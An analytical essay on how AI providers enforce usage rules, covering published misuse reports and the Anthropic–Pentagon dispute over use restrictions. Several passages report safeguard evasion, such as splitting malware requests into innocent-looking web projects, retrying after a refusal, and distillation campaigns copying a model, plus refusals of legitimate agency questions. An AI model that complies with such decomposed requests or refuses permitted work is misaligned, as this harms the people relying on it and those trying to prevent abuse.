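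If a recruiter needs three minutes to read an application, reading the 350 she would otherwise reject unread takes 17.5 hours for a single vacancy. An employer that skips the reading saves that time, and the model provider is very unlikely to notice. If the provider does notice, it will probably act first against the ranking firm, which then bears most of the penalty while the employer keeps the benefit. The provider's penalties therefore deter employers very little, and any compliance must come from the employer's own standards, its fear of discrimination law or the design of the tool.

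The ranking firm is easier to influence than the recruiter. It has signed the contract, and its product depends on the model, so a suspension could ruin the firm. Even a small risk of suspension may persuade it to add a review screen, particularly if the screen costs little and helps sales. A rarely enforced rule might therefore change the software without much changing how the recruiter behaves.

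A rule also cannot deter an employer that has never seen it. For a March 2026 report on how little AI companies police developers, PIRG tested the developer sign-up process at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. A provider that asked each new developer what it was building could then show it the relevant rule. This would cost far less than monitoring and at least give the rule a chance to work.

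Anthropic's November 2026 revision makes it possible to test the argument properly. Rijo reports that Anthropic no longer lists automatically generated content for publication among its high-risk uses, so that rule no longer requires publishers to have a person review the content and to disclose the use of AI. Researchers could estimate how much effect the requirement had by comparing the publishers' practices before and after the change, and with those of publishers that use other companies' models. If reviews and disclosures continue at the same rate, publishers were probably doing them for other reasons, such as their reputation or the law. A clear drop would be good evidence that a rule can change behaviour even when customers have little reason to fear a sanction.

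## What the published misuse reports show

Providers disclose almost nothing about customers who skip a required review, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a series of disruption reports on the spies, scammers and propagandists they have removed from their services. These reports are the most detailed public record of providers enforcing their own rules, so they are a natural place to look for action against lawful applications like the ranking tool.

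### From a lead to a publication

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the web page of the team that investigates misuse of its Claude models, lists four sources of leads: detection software, the staff who enforce the usage policy, partner organisations and public information. Investigators examine the activity to learn what the person was doing and, if the evidence allows, who it was. Anthropic then bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its classifiers, and shares them with governments, other companies or the public when it thinks this is relevant, so readers see only the cases it decided to publish.

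Outside information can matter a great deal to an investigation. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts used to write phishing emails in several languages and debug hacking tools. Polite emails and snippets of code prove little by themselves, but at least one account was registered with an address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, and some of the code resembled malware that the security firms Volexity and Proofpoint had already described. OpenAI disabled the accounts and gave other companies technical traces (indicators) by which they could recognise the same group.

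Other platforms also supply leads. In 2026 WhatsApp tipped off OpenAI about a scam network probably based in Cambodia, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026). The network ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated law enforcement. It used ChatGPT to translate messages to victims and to do office work such as recording its workers' debts and fines. Some conversations mentioned detention and attempts to escape, which fits reports that gangs traffic people and force them to run such scams.

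### The three series

OpenAI began its series of reports in February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Its last report with a large set of cases, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), appeared in February 2026 and names seven operations. OpenAI has since published shorter reports, including one in June on two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that posted about American technology policy and the effect of data centres on electricity prices, and another on the July extraction campaign. The newest, from 8 October, describes one influence operation from Russia and one from Iran, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

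Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025. Its newest, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out on 10 September and covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report is much longer than OpenAI's recent ones, and in it Anthropic often admits where safeguards failed.

Google's reports come from its Threat Intelligence Group, which also tracks hackers who don't use Google's models. The May 2026 issue of the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws on its own research, on Gemini (Google's family of models), and on the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins. Google can therefore see some attacks from the victim's side, which OpenAI and Anthropic rarely can. The issue describes the first case the group had found of an attacker with a zero-day exploit (one that targets a flaw the software's maker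 doesn't know about) that Google believes was developed with AI. The newest issue, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools, according to Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page.

### Sorting the cases

The first table sorts cases by harm, mostly under the publishers' own headings. It includes two issues of OpenAI's report because the newest has only two cases. It leaves out Google because Google's reports mix misuse of Gemini with attacks on Mandiant's clients and misuse of other companies' models, so a count would not measure action against Google's own customers.

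| Harm | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, February 2026 | OpenAI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Influence operation | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cyber intrusion | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Surveillance | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Biological research | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying a model (distillation) | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Other ("virtual targeting") | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 7 | 2 |

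Anthropic gives enough detail to sort its 44 cases further. Some actors fit two groups or used several routes, but the second table counts each case once, under the group that fits best.

| Sorted by | Group | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | State bodies, their contractors and defence suppliers | 17 |
| | AI developers copying Claude | 7 |
| | Other companies | 4 |
| | Scientists, and resellers that served them | 5 |
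| | Criminals after money | 3 |
| | Political activists and groups | 3 |
| | Other or unclear | 5 |
| Access route | Anthropic's own chat or coding products | 8 |
| | API, including stolen keys | 4 |
| | Resellers and proxy services | 10 |
| | Unclear | 22 |
| How Anthropic found it | Its own detection or investigation | 12 |
| | A tip from outside | 2 |
| | First lead not given | 30 |

The operators in both of OpenAI's October cases used ChatGPT. OpenAI traced them to Russia and Iran but did not identify who was ultimately in charge. It thought the Iranian operation looked like the work of a hired commercial actor. The February issue covered misuse through the API as well as ChatGPT, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026).

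Deployers build their products on the API, but in three of Anthropic's four API cases the deployer was a victim whose key had been stolen. A thief's requests are hidden among the deployer's own, and the deployer pays for them. If Anthropic suspended the account, it would cut off the deployer along with the thief.

None of the 53 cases involves a lawful business whose application harmed people because of the setting they used it in, though a few come close.

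In the closest case, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 users, who had to buy coins to keep chatting. The studio paid real people to make video calls and follow users on social media, which made the other profiles look genuine. Its standing instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". An app that told its users they were talking to an AI could have sent nearly the same requests.

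So Anthropic did uncover a harm that depended on the setting, but this was deliberate fraud. The company also disguised its payment system from Apple's and Google's app reviewers and reached Claude through resellers with rotating accounts. Anthropic doesn't explain what first drew its attention, but it says it often catches accounts from such proxy networks through general checks for account abuse. A studio with the same apps and one properly registered account would probably have been harder to notice.

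Three other companies sold the forbidden activity itself. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites whose politics changed with the audience, an Istanbul technology firm sold a system for manipulating Malaysian elections, and a surveillance vendor sorted social media users by location and political leaning. Unlike these companies' customers, an employer who buys the ranking tool wants help with a lawful task.

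Some AI developers in the distillation cases also harmed their own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, and some of the requests from Moonshot's customers contained confidential company data and working passwords. The secret transfer of data caused the harm, regardless of how the customers meant to use the answers.

The biology cases show the best attempt to judge context. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Similar work can lead to vaccines, but Anthropic was more worried because the researchers planned to do it at a military institute, and it investigated further. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in these cases meant harm. A provider can evidently consider the institution behind a request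 once the request looks dangerous enough for someone to review it.

### What the cases prove

The reports are good evidence that providers can detect serious misuse, partly because outsiders can check some of the findings. Anthropic matched text that Claude wrote for a Russian state-media operation to an identical post by Sputnik Africa on X. In July 2026 Microsoft described the same method of attacking hotel guests through Wi-Fi that Anthropic attributes to a Russian espionage group. Anthropic's findings on the surveillance vendor agree with a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories.

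Providers may also be able to detect influence operations early, because the people who run them plan campaigns and write posts with a model before anything appears on social media. Anthropic says most of the content it found drew little or no genuine engagement. But it also says it can no longer track an operation once the material goes live, and has to rely on public research to learn what happened next.

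OpenAI's October case is a reason not to treat low impact as the rule. The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for. OpenAI rated the operation's impact at five on a six-point scale, the highest rating it has given so far, because politicians in several countries had probably commented publicly as a result. OpenAI could not confirm everything in the operators' internal reports, and found that they had asked ChatGPT for incidents they could falsely take credit for.

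The cases also show that banned users often have other suppliers. The dating studio used Claude for conversation, another company's small model to suggest replies to its human workers, and a third model to edit pictures. A platform for virologists sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, stopped trying to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

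OpenAI has reported the same pattern for well over a year. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes Chinese actors who used, or tried to use, both OpenAI's models and those of another American lab, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that people may use different models for different parts of a job. Tips between providers are therefore valuable. For example, Anthropic found a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya because OpenAI had told it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's own service.

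Anthropic also admits weaknesses in its safeguards. Claude refused an Iranian developer's open requests for malicious software nine times out of ten, but the developer had more success after breaking the work into small, innocent-looking web projects. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request and then complied when the user asked again.

### What the selection hides

Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. That is a sensible way to warn other companies about new methods, but the proportions in the tables therefore reflect which cases the publisher chose. They don't show that surveillance is ten times as common as scams on Claude.

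Providers rarely publish totals, and the ones they do publish are hard to connect to the reported cases. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March 2026, a tiny share of the accounts it bans for all reasons. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over attempts to copy its models. But OpenAI's public total of disrupted networks was "more than 40" both in October 2025 and in August 2026, when Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reported another case.

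For the biology section of its report, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The published cases are therefore unusual even within a group that Anthropic already considered risky. The reports would be much easier to interpret if they included similar searches for the other harms.

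Misuse that Anthropic's own systems missed is harder to see. In the Kenyan case and in a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, an outsider's tip led Anthropic to the accounts, so its systems had either missed them or not yet led to action. Two cases can't show how often this happens, and the 30 cases without a stated lead might include more tips or none.

It is also uncertain how long misuse continues before a provider stops it. OpenAI identified articles by the Iranian operation from as early as July 2025, about 15 months before it announced the ban, but the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the start. A hacktivist who attacked European political parties ran a campaign on stolen Claude keys for a month. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in a copying campaign by Alibaba between May and July 2026. A ban at that point may still have been worthwhile,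 but most of the copying had probably already happened.

The publishers also don't say how often banned people return. After Anthropic banned the virologists' platform in May 2026, its operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. A consultant to Mali's intelligence service had used Claude to design a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The service runs that system on its own machines with other models, so the ban ended Claude's help with the design but not the surveillance. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting both failures, but readers can't tell whether they are exceptions or whether most banned operators return within a week.

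Selection may also explain why the count includes no lawful businesses. A provider might not notice their breaches, might settle with them privately, or might not consider the breaches "misuse" of the kind its threat team investigates. A provider may also act against a business without including it in its reports. OpenAI suspended the toy maker FoloToy, but FoloToy is not among the seven named operations in the report OpenAI published three months later.

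Even so, the teams, detection tools and tips behind the reports mostly concern organised, deliberate abuse. Anthropic's 2026 report made weapons software a separate category soon after the company introduced classifiers to detect weapons work. Investigators tend to find more of what their employer tells them to look for. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a comparable investigation of hiring tools, tenant screening or medical chatbots, so the count is weak evidence of how many such applications break the rules. It more strongly suggests that providers have not yet shown they can find the ones that do.

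### What publication is good for

Disruption reports are mainly warnings to people who might face the same attackers, so they should not be dismissed for making poor statistics. Other companies can search their own systems for the domains, addresses and account names that Anthropic lists. Officials learn about methods they might otherwise discover only after an attack, and Anthropic argues that providers now see threats that even governments cannot. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that OpenAI shared information on both October operations with the authorities. Journalists and researchers can investigate the names in the reports.

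Providers also have good reasons to leave things out. A detailed account of how someone evaded a safeguard can teach others to do it. Anthropic withheld the countries, institutions, biological agents and techniques in its biology cases, partly because naming the scientists could expose them to harm. It gave Apple and Google the details of how the dating apps evaded review, but did not publish them. It published only a small sample of the methods that rivals used to extract Claude's reasoning.

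These reasons justify withholding case details, but they are much weaker for aggregate figures. An offender learns little from the number of networks a provider banned last year. Detection rates are more sensitive, since a low rate for one kind of scam might attract scammers. A provider could publish these rates after a delay and only for broad categories, or let an independent auditor see more detailed rates.

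### What would test the reach

Like ban counts, misuse reports would be more useful if they broke cases down by rule and by whether an outsider raised the case, and they could add the access route. The median time from the first violating request to the ban, and the number of requests in that period, would show how much damage the provider prevented. The number of requests is needed because a week matters more at three million exchanges a day than at thirty. Providers could also count how many banned groups they caught again within, say, 90 days, though that number would rise both when more offenders return and when the provider gets better at recognising them.

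With figures for tips, a provider could even estimate what it had missed, using a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose its own systems find 60 networks in a year. Outside researchers, working separately, identify 20 networks that used its models, and 12 of those are already on the provider's list. The provider had caught 12 of the 20, or 60%, so its 60 networks are probably about 60% of the total:

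60 × 20 / 12 = 100

Between them, the provider and the researchers would have found 68 networks and missed about 32. The estimate depends on the two searches being independent. Both would probably notice the most conspicuous operations more easily, which would increase the overlap between their findings and mean that more than 32 networks had been missed. The provider would also have to record whether it already knew about each network when a tip arrived.

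The same method would be hard to apply to the ranking tool because there is almost no outside list. People who find an unfair hiring product rarely know whose model it uses.

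## Incentives to enforce, and customers who refuse the rules

That anonymity also protects the provider. If nobody knows whose model scored a rejected applicant, nobody can sue the provider or criticise it in the press. Enforcing the rule on human review would then lose the provider a customer and bring it little benefit.

### When a provider drops a customer

Suppose a provider cares only about money and learns that a customer is breaking its usage policy. If it keeps the customer, it earns a profit, G. It also runs a risk, with probability p, that someone will trace the resulting harm back to it, and it would then lose an amount L in legal costs, fines and business. It drops the customer only when

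p × L > G

Suppose the ranking firm brings the provider $250,000 in profit, and there is a 2% chance that someone connects the unread rejections to the provider, which would cost it $3 million. The expected loss is 2% of $3 million, or $60,000. That is less than the profit, so the provider keeps the firm. It would drop the firm if either the chance rose above 8.3% or the loss rose above $12.5 million while the other stayed the same.

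The provider's calculation leaves out the harm to applicants. Whether they lose $100,000 in wages or $100 million, the provider still compares $60,000 with $250,000. A larger harm can raise p or L by attracting lawyers and reporters. But if the harm is spread across thousands of people who each know only that they were rejected, it can grow a great deal before anyone traces it.

Scammers are much easier to drop. If a scammer's account brings in $200 of profit and the possible loss is again $3 million, the provider gains by closing the account once the chance of exposure passes one in 15,000. A provider that considered only money would therefore ban many criminals and few lawful businesses. The published misuse reports fit that pattern, but they would also fit it if providers couldn't see what lawful businesses were doing wrong.

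Milder sanctions are easier to justify financially. If a warning to the ranking firm cost $500 in staff time and halved the chance of exposure, it would save the provider $30,000 in expected losses, so even a purely selfish provider would send one.

A provider that would keep a customer regardless of any breach it found would have less reason to look for breaches. An investigation could then prevent only the losses that a warning would prevent. It would also leave a record that a rejected applicant's lawyer could use to show that the provider knew about the breach.

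### What pushes a provider, and what holds it back

Publicity can suddenly raise p from near zero to 1. OpenAI's quick suspensions of FoloToy and the developer of the Dean Phillips bot fit the rule, since neither customer can have brought in enough revenue to outweigh the embarrassment.

Regulators add little to L for a breach like the unread rejections, because the EU's AI Act does not require providers to enforce their policies and discrimination law applies first to the employer.

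Employees can push harder, because they are expensive to replace and some of them care about the people the calculation leaves out. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its employees protested. Before OpenAI published principles for its national security work, it held listening sessions across the company and brought in an outside expert, David Kris, to help. Employees of OpenAI and Google have also filed a court brief supporting a competitor, Anthropic, in the dispute with the Pentagon described below, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But employees can object only to what they know about. They learn of a military contract from the news, but no one at the company sees a recruiter skip 350 applications.

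Competition discourages enforcement. If the ranking firm can move to another company's model in a week, the provider that drops it loses $250,000 and the applicants gain nothing, so even a provider that counted the harm to applicants might hesitate. Providers already warn each other about spies and scammers, but if they agreed to refuse a lawful business, they would probably face questions under competition law.

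A provider also has less reason to enforce a rule when it is unsure of the violation. If it is only half sure that the firm broke the rule, the expected loss falls to $30,000 while the profit at stake stays the same. A wrongful suspension like Belo's also brings bad publicity.

### Usage terms as a defence in court

Lawsuits ought to give providers a strong incentive to enforce their policies, since a large verdict would cost them more than any newspaper story. But providers have reduced that risk with contracts that require customers to indemnify them. If an applicant sued OpenAI over the ranking tool, OpenAI's loss would mostly be whatever the ranking firm could not afford to cover.

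Providers also use their terms as a defence. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed, among other things, his "misuse" of the chatbot. It cited terms that barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from getting around its safeguards. This is an argument in a pleading, not a court's finding, and Raine had an account with OpenAI directly.

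A job applicant has not agreed to the provider's terms, so the provider could not accuse her of breaking them. It could instead accuse the ranking firm or the employer, much as Workday argues that its customers made the decisions. If courts accepted that defence whenever the policy forbade the conduct, a provider could lower L just by writing a rule. Enforcing the rule would then add cost without much legal benefit.

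Courts could refuse the defence to a provider that knew of a breach and ignored it. That would encourage providers to act on the breaches they know about, but it would also give them more reason to avoid learning about others. A better test would be whether the provider took reasonable steps to find out, such as asking vendors of hiring software how their customers review the results, so that a provider could not benefit from never having asked.

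### Providers that gave up revenue

Cost alone does not explain all of a provider's decisions. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by entities in China or another unsupported country, wherever those companies operate. An executive estimated the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic may have expected to benefit, since such customers might copy its models and the decision would please officials in Washington. But nobody had traced a particular harm to those customers, and many presumably used Claude for ordinary work.

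The Pentagon dispute cost more and is better documented, but it is only partly comparable to the ranking tool case. The Pentagon refused to accept the rules in its contract and Anthropic refused to delete them, so this was not a case of Anthropic catching a customer breaking its rules and closing the account.

### Two restrictions and a demand for "all lawful uses"

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. This undisputed history appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*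 (2026).

The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, among other things. It always kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's own AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous fighting and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given the harm a mistake could cause. Anthropic also believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

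On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Department contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

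The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 3 March he made formal determinations under section 3252 of the military's code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which covers federal purchasing more widely. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the Department's risk memo, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

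### A rule that Anthropic could not check

The court described the policy for the Department as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technologically or directly see how the Department used the model. Claude Gov assigned risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the software that produced them could not block anything. Once a model was running on the Department's systems, Anthropic could not change it or shut it down.

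Anthropic therefore risked its contract over two rules whose violation it would probably never have detected. The rules may still have had some effect, because government lawyers read contracts and an official planning a forbidden use might have worried that a colleague would report it to an inspector or to Congress. The Department evidently thought they mattered, because it spent months trying to remove them.

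The Department had negotiated its terms line by line, and its contractors and staff knew about the two restrictions. An employer may never have seen the rule on reviewing job applications, so that rule is unlikely to have the same effect.

Under the simple rule, Anthropic should have given in, because people outside a classified system were unlikely to trace a harm to Claude and the government's threats had made refusal very expensive. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. Anthropic feared that the government's full measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years.

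Amodei said that dropping the restrictions would contradict the company's values, and the size of the risk makes that easier to believe. Reputation and staff probably mattered too. AI companies sell partly on trust, and after campaigning for limits on AI for years, the company would have found it awkward to abandon two of them under threat. According to The National Law Review, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, later noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since its exclusion. That rise came during an AI boom, so it does not prove that refusing benefited the company, and Amodei could not have counted on it in February.

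### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in California over the first statute and in Washington over the second. A federal judge in California provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on nearly every claim on 27 August.

The judge held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had punished the company without first giving it a chance to respond. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the Department had failed to explain why it could not use milder measures. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could reach into deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other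 model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

She left the Department free to choose another supplier but struck down the penalties that went beyond that choice, including Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government conceded that the ban had no statutory basis.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person", rather than an adversary, will sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, concluded that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse some tasks. The statute did not require a bad motive, and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as having "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acts "with noble intentions".

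Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes. The National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. Such a company can also "deny" the government its product, and might now count as a supply chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

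The D.C. Circuit majority and the California judge agreed that Anthropic had shown no malice, and both readings of the law can stand because the statutes differ. They disagreed about why the government acted. The California judge noted that the Department had worked under the two restrictions for two years, and that nobody called Anthropic a security risk until the argument became public. The majority attributed the government's action to a contract dispute, noting that the Department had never retaliated during years of advocacy by Anthropic and kept negotiating after Amodei published his criticisms. The same three judges had already named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus in their April order refusing to suspend the designation, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

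The California judge's account explains the timing better, but the D.C. Circuit's account fits the January memorandum, which demanded the same term from every AI vendor before Anthropic had said much in public. The memorandum does not settle the question, because punishing a vendor for refusing a general demand can still be retaliation.

### What the loss means for other suppliers

Anthropic's win in California did not help it much with defence contractors. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had to win only once to put companies that rely on Claude for federal work at risk.

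Contracts pass the exclusion down the supply chain, as they do usage policies. A standard federal clause forbids contractors from using excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review asks whether the clause covers a contractor's back-office software, such as a human resources tool that runs on Claude. If it does, a defence contractor would have to stop using a version of the ranking tool built on Claude, even to hire warehouse staff.

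The government has also asked contractors several steps away from Anthropic to certify that they comply with its ban on using Anthropic's products. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asks employers to certify that they comply with the rule on human review. The government can insist because its contractors need its money, while a model provider that insisted might lose customers to a rival.

The ruling also increases the financial risk of usage restrictions, because a provider that refuses the government's terms could now lose the business of everyone who sells to the Department as well as the government's own. The majority's reasoning applies most directly to trained refusals, the one safeguard that still works on a network the provider cannot see.

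On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the split vote and the breadth of the ruling also make a rehearing plausible.

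### Who should decide what the military may do

The government's argument does not depend on Anthropic being hostile. Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide what the armed forces may do and answer for it at the next election, whereas nobody elected Amodei. If each supplier could forbid lawful uses, the limits on the military would depend on which companies had won its contracts, and a company with different politics could use the same power to obstruct an operation that the public supports.

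Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders told the Department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. A commander under attack can't wait for a vendor's answer. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit thought it reasonable to fear that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The court cited evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation.

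The California record weakens both examples. The refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other case, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection. Any model trained to refuse some requests could still refuse at a bad moment, so the fear is reasonable. The Department could reduce that risk by testing each model before use, which it already did.

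Anthropic accepted much of the democratic argument. Amodei wrote that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered several times to help it move to another supplier. A company does not take command of the army by declining to sell for a particular purpose, but its terms become more of a burden once the customer depends on the product. The six-month phase-out suggests that the Department did depend on Claude.

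"Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. An agency usually makes the first judgment about whether its own plans are legal, sometimes in secret, and Congress may take years to write rules for a new technology. A supplier's refusal can give Congress time to act, but the supplier has no special authority to say what the rules should be.

The two restrictions deserve different answers. Whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer is partly an engineering question, and its developer may know more about it than the Secretary does. The objection that Claude is unreliable should weaken as models improve. How much surveillance Americans should tolerate is a political question, on which Anthropic has an opinion like anyone else's. The democratic argument is therefore stronger against the surveillance restriction, although it supports hiring a different supplier far better than punishing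 one for its terms.

### The terms other governments and providers accept

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department on the day of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clause, which allows use "for all lawful purposes". The contract forbids using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. On 2 March the parties added a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons, including through commercially purchased personal data. Department intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

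OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes cannot loosen it. The published wording supports this most clearly for the Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites by date. The phrase about cases where law or policy "requires human control" has no date, and a future Department could argue that it refers to whatever policy is then in force.

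OpenAI relies more on its technical position than on these words. The Department uses the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety software and has staff with security clearances. OpenAI believes this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits, and it can terminate the contract if the Department does. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though as a rival he had as much reason to criticize the deal as OpenAI had to praise it. Still, a provider that runs its own classifiers is more likely to notice a violation than one whose risk scores go only to the customer.

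OpenAI has since published principles for all its national security and law enforcement work. Under them, it will not support mass domestic surveillance, or high-stakes decisions and uses of force without appropriate human judgment. OpenAI adopts part of the government's argument in the principles, describing itself as "not elected" and "not a government oversight body", and leaves many hard choices to accountable governments.

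| Terms | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons | How the provider would learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy for the Department, before the dispute | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare | No direct view of use |
| OpenAI's agreement with the Department, as amended in March 2026 | No intentional surveillance of US persons | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | Its own classifiers and cleared staff |
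| OpenAI's general principles | No "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring | No use of force without appropriate human judgment | Depends on the deployment; its view may be limited |
| The Department's January 2026 contract term | Any lawful use | Any lawful use | No limit beyond the law |

OpenAI's principles do not require a person to approve every action of a weapon, as long as people make informed decisions about targets, duration, area and other constraints. They also allow some help with targeting, subject to closer review. A government could follow these principles and still do things that Anthropic's flat ban would have excluded. OpenAI plans to build up precedents as it applies the principles to real requests, but it promises to share them only inside the company, so outsiders will find it hard to judge how strict the principles are.

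Civilian agencies get exceptions too, such as the limit on suspension in OpenAI's federal agreement. Anthropic reserves the right to adapt its restrictions for "certain governmental customers". The adapted terms must suit the customer's public mission and legal powers, and Anthropic must judge the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. Anthropic does not promise to publish the terms or to let anyone else review that judgment.

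These exceptions also matter to people far from any battlefield. A contract tailored to a particular agency might relax Anthropic's ban on suggesting criminal justice decisions, and a prisoner denied parole could not tell from the public policy whether the ban had applied to her case.

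## What remains once the weights are public

The Department of War had to negotiate over Claude's restrictions because only Anthropic could supply the model. A customer that dislikes a provider's rules can sometimes avoid negotiating by choosing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the provider. The ranking firm, for example, could buy a suitable server, install an open-weight model and connect its software to it. Its instructions could stay the same, and recruiters might notice no difference.

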